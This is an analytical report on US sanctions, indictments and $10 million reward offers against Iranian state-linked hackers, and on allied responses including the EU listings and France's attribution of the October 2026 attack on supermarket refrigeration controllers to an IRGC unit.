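| 14 September 2022 | Najee Technology, Afkar System and 10 people | Cyberattacks (Order 13694) | Ransomware attacks |
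| 2 February 2024 | 6 IRGC-CEC officials | Terrorism (Order 13224) | Leading the command behind the attacks on water utilities |
| 23 April 2024 | Mehrsam Andisheh Saz Nik, Dadeh Afzar Arman and 4 people | Terrorism (Order 13224) | Phishing and malware attacks on US companies and agencies |
| 24 August 2026 | 5 people | Cyberattacks (Order 13694) | Break-ins at critical infrastructure; theft of digital assets |

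OFAC listed 81 people in these eight rounds, and 45 of them worked for Rana, which the Treasury called a front company for the MOIS. According to the official statements in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Hackers* (2020), Rana broke into about 15 American companies, mostly in the travel business, and this access could help the ministry follow people it considered a threat. Rana also spied on Iranian students, environmentalists and refugees, and the ministry later arrested and intimidated some of them. OFAC listed whole categories of staff, including managers and programmers.

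The legal ground for sanctions sometimes reveals little about why the United States cares about an organisation. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Individuals and Entities for Human Rights Abuses and Censorship*, which announced the listing of the IRGC-CEC in 2018, described the command as having run training courses for the IRGC and tried to censor Western media, but did not mention hacking abroad. The freeze would have been the same if OFAC had accused the command of attacking American companies.

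Two months later the Treasury sanctioned the Mabna Institute for stealing for private profit, though it also accused the institute of hacking for the IRGC (The Iran Primer, *US Sanctions Iranian Hacking Network*). Iran criticised the sanctions (RFE/RL, *Iran Criticizes U.S. Sanctions Over Hacking Scheme*).

The Treasury's text shows that OFAC added five people to its sanctions list on 24 August 2026: Mojtaba Galekuhi, Keyvan Fayaz, Saber Shahbazi Ballojeh, Mohammad Reza Kadkhodai and Kahzadian. Four of the five are also defendants in the latest Mabna indictment. The Treasury also names Behzad Mesri as one of the group's two leaders, but OFAC had already listed him in March 2018 over the HBO hack, and again in February 2019 for acting for Net Peygard Samavat, one of the companies linked to Shahid Shushtari. News reports differed on the number of people listed in August 2026. Defense One's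 *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (2026) counted five. Starks (2026), in *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’*, counted four and then one more, and Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*, counted at least six.

According to the Treasury, the group often works for the MOIS. Starting in late 2023, three of its members allegedly stole data from American energy companies, defence contractors, hospitals and banks, and in summer 2024 they allegedly hacked local, state and federal offices. The hackers were among nearly 60 people, companies and ships that OFAC sanctioned that day, most of them involved in selling oil or buying weapons technology.

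### What a listing adds to the sanctions on Iran

The United States has banned most trade with Iran since 1995 and has blocked the property of Iran's government and banks since 2012. An Iranian official therefore had little lawful business with Americans before OFAC listed him. SC Magazine (2022) made this point when OFAC listed the MOIS and its minister.

Iran's intelligence ministry is the clearest case of a listing with almost no direct effect. OFAC listed it under three orders in February 2012, for supporting terrorist groups and abusing human rights in Iran and Syria. Its property was therefore already subject to freezing when OFAC listed it again under the cyber order in September 2022 and under an order on the wrongful detention of Americans a year later.

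Extra listings may still matter in negotiations, because a president who lifts one set of sanctions as part of a deal can leave another in place. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours heavy pressure on Iran, argued in *Washington Punishes Iranian Cyber Actors While Preparing to Enrich Regime* (2022) that the September 2022 listings raised awareness of Iranian hacking, but that the money Iran would gain from the sanctions relief then under discussion in nuclear talks would undermine them. If that is right, the broad sanctions put far more pressure on the government than listing a few hackers does.

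A listing restricts an individual in ways the trade ban does not. The ban mostly concerns Iran as a country, so a private Iranian who settles in Germany is largely free of it, but a listing still applies to him there. Banks around the world check customers' names against the American list, and many refuse anyone on it, even if local law doesn't require them to. The cyber order also bars the people it covers from entering the United States. How much these restrictions hurt a hacker depends on how he earns and keeps his money.

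The six IRGC-CEC officials presumably draw their salaries in rials and keep their savings in Iran. American banks already could not serve them before the 2024 sanctions. The Treasury's announcements of the eight rounds of sanctions mention no property the hackers owned in the United States. An officer who never intended to leave Iran may not notice the difference, though being listed could cause him trouble later if he wanted to retire abroad or send his savings out of the country.

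Sanctions matter more to a young programmer who hopes to emigrate, the kind of person Anderson and Sadjadpour thought indictments might deter. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that the MOIS had recruited "highly educated people" through Rana, and being sanctioned could prevent one of them from having a career abroad.

Contractors have more to lose from sanctions if they have foreign customers, but many have none. The Mabna Institute's alleged customers were in Iran, so American sanctions could not easily drive them away. A contractor that rents servers in Europe is more exposed, because its suppliers and their banks may refuse to deal with it once they recognise its name.

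Cryptocurrency reduces a hacker's exposure to sanctions but doesn't remove it. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin in a wallet whose owner keeps the password to himself. But he usually needs an exchange to turn it into ordinary money, and an exchange that obeys American law will block him if it recognises the wallet. OFAC has published wallet addresses to help exchanges recognise them since November 2018, when it listed two Iranians who had allegedly changed ransom payments from Bitcoin into rials. In 2021 it listed its first cryptocurrency exchange, a foreign company called SUEX (JD Supra, 2021).

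Sanctions on exchanges may hurt these hackers more than sanctions on the hackers themselves. On 7 August 2026 the United States sanctioned two large exchanges that it said Iran uses to stay connected to international finance (Iran Watch, *Targeting Digital Asset Exchanges Fueling the Iranian Regime*, 2026). In November it sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and key staff (U.S. Treasury Department, *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks*). When an exchange closes or loses its foreign partners, hackers who use it lose a way to spend stolen Bitcoin, even if OFAC hasn't identified them.

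The Treasury's public accusations may also cause trouble for the group it listed in August 2026. It said that the hackers often put their own profits ahead of the MOIS and that two of them had stolen data from an Iranian telecommunications company in spring 2025. If Iranian officials believe this, their own government could be a greater threat to the two men than the asset freeze.

A company outside Iran can lose a great deal from sanctions because it may depend on dollar payments and American customers. The August 2026 package includes an example from the oil trade. OFAC sanctioned La Nivernaise de Raffinage, a French cooking-oil refinery, because a Swiss trading company had bought it in 2024 and the Treasury traced that company's ownership to the Iranian shipping magnate Mohammad Hossein Shamkhani. No hacker on the list is known to have foreign assets on that scale.

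Even so, some suppliers carry on. OFAC sanctioned a Chinese firm, Wuhan Sanjiang, in October 2017 for supplying an Iranian military electronics company. One of its employees, Shi Yuhua, had sold that customer specialised sensors worth nearly $1 million, and he kept doing business with it after his employer was listed. OFAC listed him personally three months later. Once it was listed, his employer had lost its access to American business, so it had less reason to stop. The threat of listing probably works best on companies that OFAC has not yet listed, such as a European hosting provider, but it can deter them only if they know who their customer is.

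Broader sanctions can also weaken the effect of naming individuals. On 24 August 2026 the Treasury extended its powers to five sectors of the Iranian economy, including technology and digital assets. OFAC can now sanction anyone who works in those sectors, wherever they are, without evidence of hacking. This makes it easier to act against a contractor whose links to the IRGC are hard to prove. But it also exposes honest Iranian software companies to some of the same risk as companies that hack for the state, so a programmer gains less by choosing an honest employer. On the same day OFAC suspended several licences that had allowed remittances to Iran and given Iranians access to American cultural and academic institutions. As sanctions take more from ordinary Iranians, a hacker has less to lose from being sanctioned individually.

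Starks reported doubts that the August sanctions would change anyone's behaviour, and noted that much would depend on how the government enforced them.

### When an American company pays a listed hacker

Sanctions can also create legal trouble for the hackers' victims. Ransomware victims seldom know who is demanding money from them, but if that person turns out to be on the sanctions list, OFAC can fine the company that paid without showing that it knew. Hunton's *OFAC’s Updated Advisory on Ransomware Payments*, a law firm's guide, calls this strict liability, and JD Supra, a legal publisher, adds that a victim can be liable even if it could not reasonably have found out. The maximum civil fine in 2025 was $377,700 or twice the payment, whichever was larger. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations.

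The risk extends to those who help with the payment. World Services Group, a network of professional firms, pointed out that OFAC's warnings are also meant for banks and cyber insurers. The same rule would apply to a company that unknowingly hired a listed hacker as a freelance programmer.

The ransomware group that OFAC listed in September 2022 shows how this could happen. In March and April 2021 its members allegedly broke into small American businesses, including a law firm and an accounting firm, switched on BitLocker, an encryption program that comes with Windows, and demanded money for the keys. Khatibi allegedly negotiated with victims. A firm that checked his name against the list at the time would have found nothing, because OFAC added him only 17 months later.

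Such a payment could have been illegal even then, because the general ban on dealings with Iran covers payments to people there whether or not OFAC has listed them. Khatibi's listing made this existing legal risk easier to see. Insurers and ransom negotiators could now check what they knew about an attack against his name and his colleagues' names, and refuse to pay if they found a match. A hacker can avoid that check by using a new persona and a new wallet, but the victim who pays him is still liable.

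According to OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021), a company can reduce its chances of a penalty by having good security before an attack, and by reporting the attack quickly and cooperating with law enforcement afterwards. A company can also ask for a licence to pay a listed hacker, but OFAC's default is to refuse.

The policy is meant to cut off the hackers' income, because a sanctioned group that nobody will pay has less reason to attack. American victims reported more than $590 million in ransomware payments in 2021, up from $416 million in 2020, according to the Treasury's 2022 announcement. But a victim that obeys the law may lose its files. One that has already paid may be tempted to keep quiet, so OFAC offers leniency to those that report.

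## What are the $10 million reward offers meant to achieve?

The State Department offers rewards to obtain information about hackers whom American police cannot reach. The offers also publicise the hackers' names, and may make foreign travel riskier for them and their colleagues suspicious of one another. There is no public record that the United States has paid anyone for a tip about an Iranian hacker.

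### How Rewards for Justice works

Congress created the programme in 1984 to pay for information about terrorists. The law behind it, the U.S. Code's *Department of State rewards program*, now lists fifteen kinds of information that can earn a reward. Congress added information about hackers in 2017 and about foreign election interference in 2021. The hacking provision covers only people working under a foreign government's direction or control, not ordinary criminals.

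To earn a reward, a tip about a state hacker only has to help identify or locate him, whereas a tip about most terrorist crimes has to lead to an arrest or conviction, or help stop an attack. The State Department can therefore pay for a tip about a man in Tehran even though the United States cannot arrest him there. The tip might connect an online nickname to a real person, or reveal where someone lives or plans to travel.

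Informants cannot apply for the money themselves. A US agency such as the FBI or a US embassy must nominate them, and an interagency committee then reviews the case and makes a recommendation to the secretary of state, according to a State Department notice in Scoop's *Rewards for Justice*. The secretary must personally approve any reward above $100,000. Because hacking is a federal crime, the attorney general must also agree.

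Government employees cannot collect a reward for information they provide as part of their official duties, so a Turkish border guard who recognised a hacker at passport control would probably get nothing. An IRGC accountant who secretly informed on his employer could presumably still qualify, because informing would fall outside his official duties.

The programme takes tips through a website on Tor, a network that passes messages through several computers to hide where they come from. An Iranian internet provider may notice that a customer is using Tor but cannot easily see which site he visits. *IRGC-ASF Key Leaders*, a Rewards for Justice advertisement about the IRGC's aerospace force, also invites tips through the encrypted messaging app Signal. A source can send a tip anonymously, but he would probably have to identify himself to be paid, because the State Department must tell congressional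 committees who received each reward.

The department may pay in cryptocurrency and help a source move abroad, according to its announcement *Rewards for Justice Reward Offer for Information on Foreign Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021). In April 2024 the programme advertised "a plane ticket to somewhere new" (Paganini, *US offers a $10 million reward for information on four Iranian nationals*, 2024). The law also allows the secretary to protect the source's immediate family, who could be in danger if they stayed in Iran.

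The offers are for "up to" $10 million, and the secretary of state decides how much to pay, if anything. No court can review that decision. By 2013 the rewards programme had paid more than $100 million to more than 70 people, an average of roughly $1.4 million. By 2022 it had paid more than $250 million to about 125 people, an average of roughly $2 million. Individual payments may have differed widely, but an Iranian who risks execution for spying cannot count on receiving $10 million.

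### The offers on Iranian hackers

The early offers accompanied criminal charges. One was for information on Kazemi and Kashian, two employees of Emennet Pasargad whom prosecutors had charged over interference in the 2020 election (The Iran Primer's *U.S. Reward for Information on Election Hacking*). Another, in September 2022, was for information on Ahmad Khatibi and two other men accused of ransomware attacks. Since August 2024 the State Department has also advertised rewards for information on people whom prosecutors have not publicly charged.

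| Date | Subject of the offer | Main allegation | Announced alongside charges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Alireza Shafie Nasab | Hacking defence contractors and US agencies | Yes |
| 23 April 2024 | Nasab, Hossein Harooni, Reza Kazemifar and Komeil Baradaran Salmani | The same campaign | Yes |
| August 2024 | Six IRGC-CEC officials linked to CyberAv3ngers | Attacks on water utilities | No |
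| September 2024 | Three men in the Trump campaign case | Hacking and leaking campaign documents | Yes |
| October 2024 | Members of Shahid Hemmat, another IRGC-CEC unit | Attacks on US critical infrastructure | No |
| June 2025 | Hackers behind the IOControl malware, linked to CyberAv3ngers | Attacks on critical infrastructure | No |
| August 2025 | Shahid Shushtari | Hacking and propaganda | No |
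| December 2025 | Mohammad Bagher Shirinkar and Fatemeh Sedighian Kashi of Shahid Shushtari | Planning the unit's operations | No |
| August 2026 | Several alleged members of the Mabna Institute | Theft from universities, companies and agencies | Yes |
| 3 September 2026 | Amir Yaryab | Directing several IRGC-CEC hacking groups | No |

Each offer was for up to $10 million. SecurityWeek's report on CyberAv3ngers, *US Offering $10 Million Reward for Iranian ICS Hackers*, notes that the same maximum applied to a North Korean hacker and to the criminals behind the Alphv ransomware. The sum is therefore little indication of how important a particular Iranian hacker is.

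The offers usually cover more than the people named in headlines. In its December 2025 notice, the US also sought information about companies and people connected with Shahid Shushtari and about interference in American elections, according to SecurityWeek's *US Posts $10 Million Bounty for Iranian Hackers*. A tip about the unit's latest front company could therefore be useful even if the source had never met Shirinkar.

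Shirinkar was also one of the six officials in the August 2024 offer. The State Department advertised for him again 16 months later, which suggests that it still wanted information about him. The first offer had not necessarily failed, since a source might have told investigators where he worked but not where he would be a month later.

### Who leads the IRGC-CEC?

American and French officials appear to disagree about who runs the IRGC-CEC. The State Department said in September 2026 that Yaryab headed both the IRGC-CEC and its Cyber Operations Command, according to The Circuit, a news service. Greig (2026), in *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks*, also called him the IRGC-CEC's leader. But a French report two months later named Hamid Reza Lashgarian as its head. The State Department had itself described Lashgarian that way in its CyberAv3ngers offer,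 as reported by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI.

Other accounts of the September announcement give Yaryab a lower position. NigerianEye's *US places $10 million bounty on Iran cyber ops chief* (2026) described him as a senior official who leads the Cyber Operations Command inside the IRGC-CEC. The Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026), citing American information, called him a deputy responsible for cyber operations.

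The simplest explanation is that Yaryab runs operations and Lashgarian is his superior, and that some reports confused the two commands. Yaryab may also have replaced Lashgarian, in which case the French may have been using older information. Iran has not clarified this publicly. Either way, American officials consider Yaryab responsible for much of the IRGC's hacking. They say he oversees CyberAv3ngers, Shahid Hemmat and Shahid Shushtari, along with the contractors Mehrsam Andisheh Saz Nik and Dadeh Afzar Arman.

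### What an offer might achieve

A reward offer could bring in a tip that investigators would not otherwise get. The best prospects are probably former employees of contractors, who know the people involved, particularly those who have left Iran and can speak more safely. A jealous colleague or an unpaid supplier might also have a motive. Investigators often already know the hackers' names, so the most valuable information may be about their travel plans, current employers or new online identities.

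Large rewards also attract useless information. The $25 million offer for Osama bin Laden had brought in hundreds of anonymous calls by 2008 but no reliable lead. Iranian intelligence could send false tips to waste investigators' time or find out what they already know. Anonymous tips are especially hard to check, and a source inside Iran takes a risk every time he answers a follow-up question.

The rewards might also create distrust inside the units. The December 2025 offer said that Shirinkar and Sedighian Kashi had "a close relationship" and planned operations together. "Help us take the smile off their faces", the programme wrote on social media, according to CyberScoop. Their colleagues might wonder how the Americans knew about the relationship and who would talk next. If the unit then investigated its own staff or told them less about each other's work, its operations could slow down.

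There is no public evidence that this has happened. The IRGC presumably assumed long before the offers appeared that foreign agencies were trying to recruit its staff, so the offers may not have worried it much more. Hackers may also take a detailed accusation as evidence that their messages were intercepted, and change their phones without suspecting their colleagues.

The offers could also make travel riskier for suspected hackers. A hotel clerk in Istanbul or a business contact in Dubai has little reason to care about an American arrest warrant, but might report a suspect for a share of $10 million. The added risk is greatest for people facing charges, such as the Mabna defendants, because foreign police can act on a warrant.

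A reward does not authorize anyone to make an arrest. The six officials in the CyberAv3ngers offer were already under sanctions, but none is a defendant in the main public indictments. If a tipster found one of them abroad, the United States would need a sealed charge, a new charge, or a local government willing to detain him under its own laws before he could be held.

Publicity is the offers' most certain effect, because it does not depend on anyone responding. The State Department can pay for advertising and for surveys of which media people use in a particular country. Within about a day of the Yaryab announcement, news sites in Egypt and Nigeria had repeated his name and the size of the reward. A new entry on a sanctions list seldom gets that much attention. The $10 million also costs the government nothing until it pays a reward. A US government editorial on VOA described the CyberAv3ngers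 offer as another tool, alongside sanctions, for stopping the hackers' activity.

An offer is also easier to withdraw than an indictment. In December 2024 the United States cancelled a $10 million offer for Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former al-Qaeda commander, after his forces took power in Syria and he met American diplomats. The secretary of state could likewise drop an offer for an Iranian officer as part of a political agreement, without a court's approval.

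### What the programme has paid for

Almost everything known about the programme's payments concerns terrorism. *Rewards for Justice Program Has History of Success* (Denny, 2004), a US government article, reports that the programme had paid $57 million by October 2004. The State Department has published totals since then but usually keeps recipients' names secret for their safety.

No reward for information about an Iranian hacker has been publicly disclosed, but some may have been paid. The State Department must report each payment to Congress within 30 days, including the amount and the recipient, but it can classify the report. It would have good reason to do so if the source still had relatives in Iran or still worked for the IRGC.

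Even if the government never pays a reward, someone may have sent a useful tip. Johnson (2011) reported for NPR that the government might never pay the bin Laden reward, even though American forces had found him. Important information about his couriers had come from detainees, some of whom the United States had subjected to "enhanced interrogation", and officials were unlikely to nominate them for millions of dollars. Information about a hacker can similarly come from an intercepted message, an allied spy agency, or someone who does not want to be paid.

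Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the offers succeed in buying information. Supporters cannot name a hacker exposed by a paid tip, though the programme may still be receiving tips. An arrest abroad would be better evidence, but only if officials revealed that a tip had led to it.

### A commander's location in wartime

Before 2026, American police could do little with the home address of an IRGC officer in Tehran. The New Indian Express' *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026) reports that war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. An address could now help the armed forces plan a strike.

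The rewards law specifies what a tip must lead to but does not restrict how the government uses the information. Denny wrote that the programme began as a way to help "capture or kill" terrorists. No public evidence shows that the United States has used a tip to attack a hacker, and the State Department presented the Yaryab offer as a response to cyberattacks. But an Iranian officer who reads that a country at war with his own will pay for his location could reasonably fear being attacked as well as arrested.

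Other offers make that reading more plausible. The State Department has offered up to $10 million for information on senior IRGC leaders, according to The Dallas Express' *U.S. Offers $10M Bounty for Information on Iran's Revolutionary Guard Leaders*, and up to $15 million for information on leaders of the force that runs Iran's missiles and drones. In November 2026 the department advertised up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, including its sites and personnel. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı (2026), reported that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, repeated that offer.

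The threat of a strike could frighten hackers more than a distant trial would. They might move house, avoid their offices or stop using phones, which would disrupt their work. The threat could also make potential informants more reluctant. Someone willing to help the FBI arrest a former colleague may not want to help kill him and perhaps his neighbours, and Iranian security services are likely to treat suspected informants more harshly during a war.

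Iran's most detailed objection was to the nuclear offer. State broadcaster Press TV's *‘Recruiting accomplices for crime’* (2026) reported that Iran had strongly condemned it. In a letter dated 10 November, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called the offer "repugnant and regrettable" and asked the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to condemn it. According to EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026), he argued that it could encourage espionage and endanger scientists, technical staff and facilities. He also said seeking details of sites under IAEA monitoring could weaken trust in the agency.

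The argument about safety could also apply to hackers, though it is probably stronger for a programmer at a nominally private contractor than for Yaryab, whom the United States describes as a senior military official directing attacks during a war. The argument about inspections does not apply, because the IAEA does not monitor Iran's hacking units.

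## What have US allies done?

US allies have often backed American accusations against Iran, but they have charged and sanctioned far fewer hackers than the United States has. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack in 2022. The European Union has sanctioned one hacking company and two leaders of an older group. France requested arrest warrants in November 2026, four weeks after the attack on refrigerators in French shops.

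### Albania

On 15 July 2022 hackers destroyed Albanian government data and took public services offline. A few weeks earlier, the government had closed many of its service counters and told people to apply online. A persona called Homeland Justice claimed the attack and objected to Albania sheltering the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group with a camp near the port of Durrës.

American officials spent weeks in Albania helping to restore the systems and find the culprits. On 7 September Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and gave the Iranian embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. No country is known to have broken off relations over a cyberattack before. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022) supported the accusation the same day and promised further action, and two days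 later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the MOIS. Britain also blamed Iran. NATO's members acknowledged Albania's finding in a joint statement, but the alliance did not itself accuse Iran. Iran denied responsibility.

The attacks continued after the break. Within days, hackers disrupted the computer system Albanian police use at border crossings, and Homeland Justice later published stolen police files. The group claimed attacks on the Albanian parliament and a telephone company in December 2023, on the national statistics institute in early 2024 and on the city government of Tirana in June 2025.

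The attacks continued after Albania broke off relations with Iran, though nobody can say how many there would have been otherwise. The break left Albania with fewer ways to respond to later attacks, because it no longer had an Iranian ambassador to summon or expel. Rama said afterwards that he had considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but decided against it.

### How EU sanctions work

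The EU has had a sanctions list for cyberattacks since 2019. A member state or the EU's foreign policy chief proposes a name and supplies the evidence. Diplomats from the 27 member states examine the proposal, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, decides.

The Council then freezes the listed person's assets in the EU and forbids EU citizens and companies to give him money or other resources, according to Help Net Security's *EU sanctions Chinese company behind 65,000-device hack*. He also cannot enter or travel through the EU. Unlike the United States, the EU does not threaten foreign banks with secondary sanctions, so a bank in Dubai can ignore the European list if it has no business in Europe.

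The Council can add a name only if no member state votes against it. When EU governments wrote the treaties, they kept their vetoes over foreign policy, including sanctions, so that a majority could not commit them to a quarrel with another country. A government with citizens in Iranian prisons, for example, might hesitate to approve new sanctions. France therefore has to persuade the other 26 governments to agree or abstain. If it succeeds, the sanctions apply in all 27 countries.

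A listed person can sue in the EU's General Court, which may cancel the listing if the Council cannot support its reasons with evidence. Governments are reluctant to show judges intelligence reports, so they try to rely on material they can disclose. This probably slows the process, but it gives the accused a better chance to see the case against him than he would have in the United States.

### Which Iranians are on the allies' lists?

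Emennet Pasargad, the company linked to Shahid Shushtari, appears to be the first Iranian name on the EU's cyber sanctions list. The EU added it on 16 March 2026, more than four years after American prosecutors charged two of its employees and well after the group began using a newer company name. The French Foreign Ministry's *The EU sanctions several private cyber offensive ecosystem actors* (2026) blamed the company for attacks on the satirical newspaper *Charlie Hebdo* in 2023 and on the 2024 Paris Olympics. After the March 2026 round of sanctions, the list contained 19 people and seven organisations across all countries.

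National Technology News' *EU sanctions Chinese and Iranian firms over cyber attacks* reports the Council's allegations that Emennet broke into a French subscriber database, tried to sell the data, and compromised a Swedish text-message service. The Council also said that the company compromised advertising billboards to spread disinformation during the Olympics. French investigators later wrote that the victim discovered the intrusion before any images could appear, so the Council's wording makes the operation sound more successful than it was.

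The EU also has a separate sanctions list for human rights abuses in Iran. On 24 July 2026 it added Nima Salehi and five Iranian judges to this list, Reuters reported in *EU sanctions Iranian judges leading cyber group figure* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (CFSP) 2026/1850* (2026) describes Salehi as the founder of Ashiyane, a hacking group that works closely with the IRGC and Iran's cyber police. Ashiyane allegedly attacked domestic opponents and foreign institutions, but the Council listed Salehi because the group had helped the government suppress the opposition. In October 2011, the EU had listed another man, Behrouz Kamalian, as Ashiyane's head.

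The human rights list is much longer than the cyber list. It covered 269 people and 53 organisations after the July round, according to Al Arabiya (2026). For Salehi, the consequences are the same as under the cyber regime. The human rights sanctions also ban exports of equipment that Iran could use for repression, such as systems for monitoring telephone and internet traffic (Politis, *EU Imposes New Sanctions on Iran Over Human Rights and Military Programmes*).

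Britain has run its own sanctions since it left the EU, so the foreign secretary can list someone without other countries' agreement. He or she needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that the person was involved in a cyberattack. British law also freezes the assets of any company that a listed person controls, even if that person owns less than half of it, which American law does not do automatically. A listed contractor could therefore not escape the freeze simply by registering the company's shares in a relative's name. But Britain has used its cyber list mostly against Russians. It sanctioned Vahid Majid, the head of Iran's cyber police, in November 2022, but on human rights grounds.

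Canada and Australia have acted mainly against the IRGC as a whole. Canada put the IRGC on its terrorist list in June 2024, which requires Canadian banks to freeze the group's property. Australia expelled Iran's ambassador in August 2025, after its security service concluded that the IRGC was behind arson attacks on Jewish targets in Sydney and Melbourne. That November, Australia listed the IRGC as a state sponsor of terrorism. EU foreign ministers agreed in January 2026 to put the IRGC on the EU's terrorist list.

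| Who acted | Target | Date | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Behrouz Kamalian of Ashiyane | October 2011 | Human rights |
| Britain | Vahid Majid, head of the cyber police | November 2022 | Human rights |
| Canada | IRGC | June 2024 | Terrorism |
| Australia | IRGC | November 2025 | State sponsorship of terrorism |
| EU | IRGC | Agreed January 2026 | Terrorism |
| EU | Emennet Pasargad | March 2026 | Cyberattacks |
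| EU | Nima Salehi of Ashiyane | July 2026 | Human rights |

Britain, Canada and Australia have also supported American measures without copying them. In September 2022, when the United States charged three Iranians over ransomware and sanctioned ten, agencies from the three allies co-signed a technical warning about the same hackers. Companies in those countries learned from it how to recognise the attacks, but the allies brought no new charges against the suspects.

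### The attack on French refrigerators

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites. They started continuous defrosting and set the target temperature to 50°C, which the equipment held for about six hours, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Food spoiled, and at least 15 sites had fires.

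The victims included the supermarket chains Carrefour, Leclerc, Intermarché and Casino, as well as small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. At the same time, the hackers interfered with Schneider Electric controllers at several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. The French broadcaster BFMTV put the losses at several million euros, but Intermarché alone reported losing "tens of millions of euros" in a day.

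The attack was probably not difficult. The manufacturer of many of the controllers said some were obsolete or ran outdated software (Satter and Stargardter, 2026, *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks*). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ruled out a sophisticated attack and pointed to basic security failings (Le Monde Informatique, *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*).

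A second wave followed at the start of November. It reached businesses in at least 11 European countries and three sites of the French national blood service, where staff prevented any damage to blood products. The French accusation against Iran covers only the October attack.

### What France published as evidence

On 9 November, the French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR, published *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), numbered CERTFR-2026-CTI-009. In it, the French military's cyber command and procurement agency, the foreign and domestic intelligence services, and ANSSI jointly concluded that the IRGC had ordered the attack and that Shahid Kaveh had carried it out.

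They gave four reasons:

- The servers behind the refrigeration attack had also searched for Schneider Electric controllers in the same period, using a method that Shahid Kaveh had used since at least April 2026. The method sends messages in Modbus, a common language for industrial machines, through port 502.
- The attackers found their targets with FOFA, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, which the unit regularly uses.
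- CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet linked to the unit, publicised the attack on 13 October.
- The attackers' servers contained traces of Farsi.

None of these clues is conclusive. Port 502 is the standard port for Modbus, anyone can use FOFA, and a propaganda outlet can publicise someone else's attack. The shared servers are the best evidence because they connect the refrigerators to a wider search for industrial targets, but the published link from those servers to Shahid Kaveh relies on similar methods.

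Other details make the accusation more convincing. In March and April 2026 the unit had claimed a sabotage campaign that included Israeli refrigeration equipment, and in April it had searched for Schneider Electric controllers in France. According to CERT-FR, the unit had possessed scripts for finding and controlling such equipment since at least June 2024. The report does not explain how France knows about the scripts, so the information may have come from intelligence. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said investigators had also found internet addresses leading to devices in Iran.

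Satter and Stargardter could not establish exactly how France reached its conclusion. Intelligence Online's *Comment Paris a attribué à Téhéran la cyberattaque sur ses supermarchés* (2026) described secret exchanges at the highest level of the French state before the announcement. The public evidence makes Shahid Kaveh a very plausible culprit.

An annex names and pictures three men: Hamid Reza Lashgarian as head of the IRGC-CEC, and Mahdi Lashgarian and Reza Salarvand as commanders of Shahid Kaveh. Both Lashgarians were already on the US sanctions list. Salarvand had not been publicly identified before, Martin noted, so France contributed at least one new name. No court has heard the evidence against the three accused men.

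### The French response

Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot presented the accusation at a meeting of G7 foreign ministers in Paris and summoned Iran's ambassador. He called the attack the first large-scale cyber sabotage on French soil. France did not expel anyone in response, although it had expelled two Iranian embassy employees in August over an assault on French diplomats in Iran (French Foreign Ministry, *Expulsion of two employees of the Iranian Embassy in France*, 2026). It reserved the right to take further measures, including secret ones (Poireault, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*, 2026).

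Iran's foreign ministry rejected France's accusation the next day and warned that Iran would take "necessary and appropriate" measures against illegal foreign activities, according to Xinhua's *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque* (2026).

On the day of the announcement, Beccuau opened a judicial investigation into suspected organised cybercrime. In this French procedure, an investigating judge takes over from the prosecutor, looks for evidence for and against the suspects, and decides whether to send them to trial. The judge also decides whether to issue the international arrest warrants that Beccuau requested.

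The investigation targets the head of Shahid Kaveh, his two deputies and anyone else investigators identify. Beccuau did not name the three suspects. They may not be the three men in the annex, because the annex lists the head of the whole IRGC-CEC and two commanders of the unit.

In the French case, prosecutors allege that the hackers acted to serve the interests of a foreign power, an aggravating circumstance that France added to its criminal code in 2024. A French court could therefore have to decide whether the attack served Iran, which most of the American charges do not require.

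France can also try defendants in their absence. In May 2024 a Paris court tried three senior Syrian officials this way and convicted them of complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes. A similar trial of the Iranians would bring the evidence into open court, though the accused would not be there to contest it. If police later caught one of them, he could have a new trial.

In 2023, hackers broke into a text-message service in Sweden and used it to send about 15,000 messages calling for revenge on people who had burned copies of the Quran. Swedish officials blamed the IRGC in September 2024, but the prosecutor closed the case because he saw no realistic prospect of extraditing the suspects.

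### The push for EU sanctions

Barrot said on 10 November that European sanctions would include entry bans and asset freezes. He wanted to deter anyone "in Iran or elsewhere" from repeating the attack (Xinhua, *Le MAE français menace de prendre des mesures contre l'Iran*, 2026). On 16 November he took the evidence to the other EU foreign ministers in Brussels and asked for a list of people and organisations to sanction within a month (The Jerusalem Post, *France accuses Iran of cyberattacks on supermarket fridges, seeks EU sanctions*). The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, confirmed that the EU was preparing sanctions.

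The EU had not announced the sanctions by 5 December 2026, but Barrot's deadline had not yet passed. Even a listing in January would be fast for the EU, which took more than three years to sanction Emennet for the hack of *Charlie Hebdo*.

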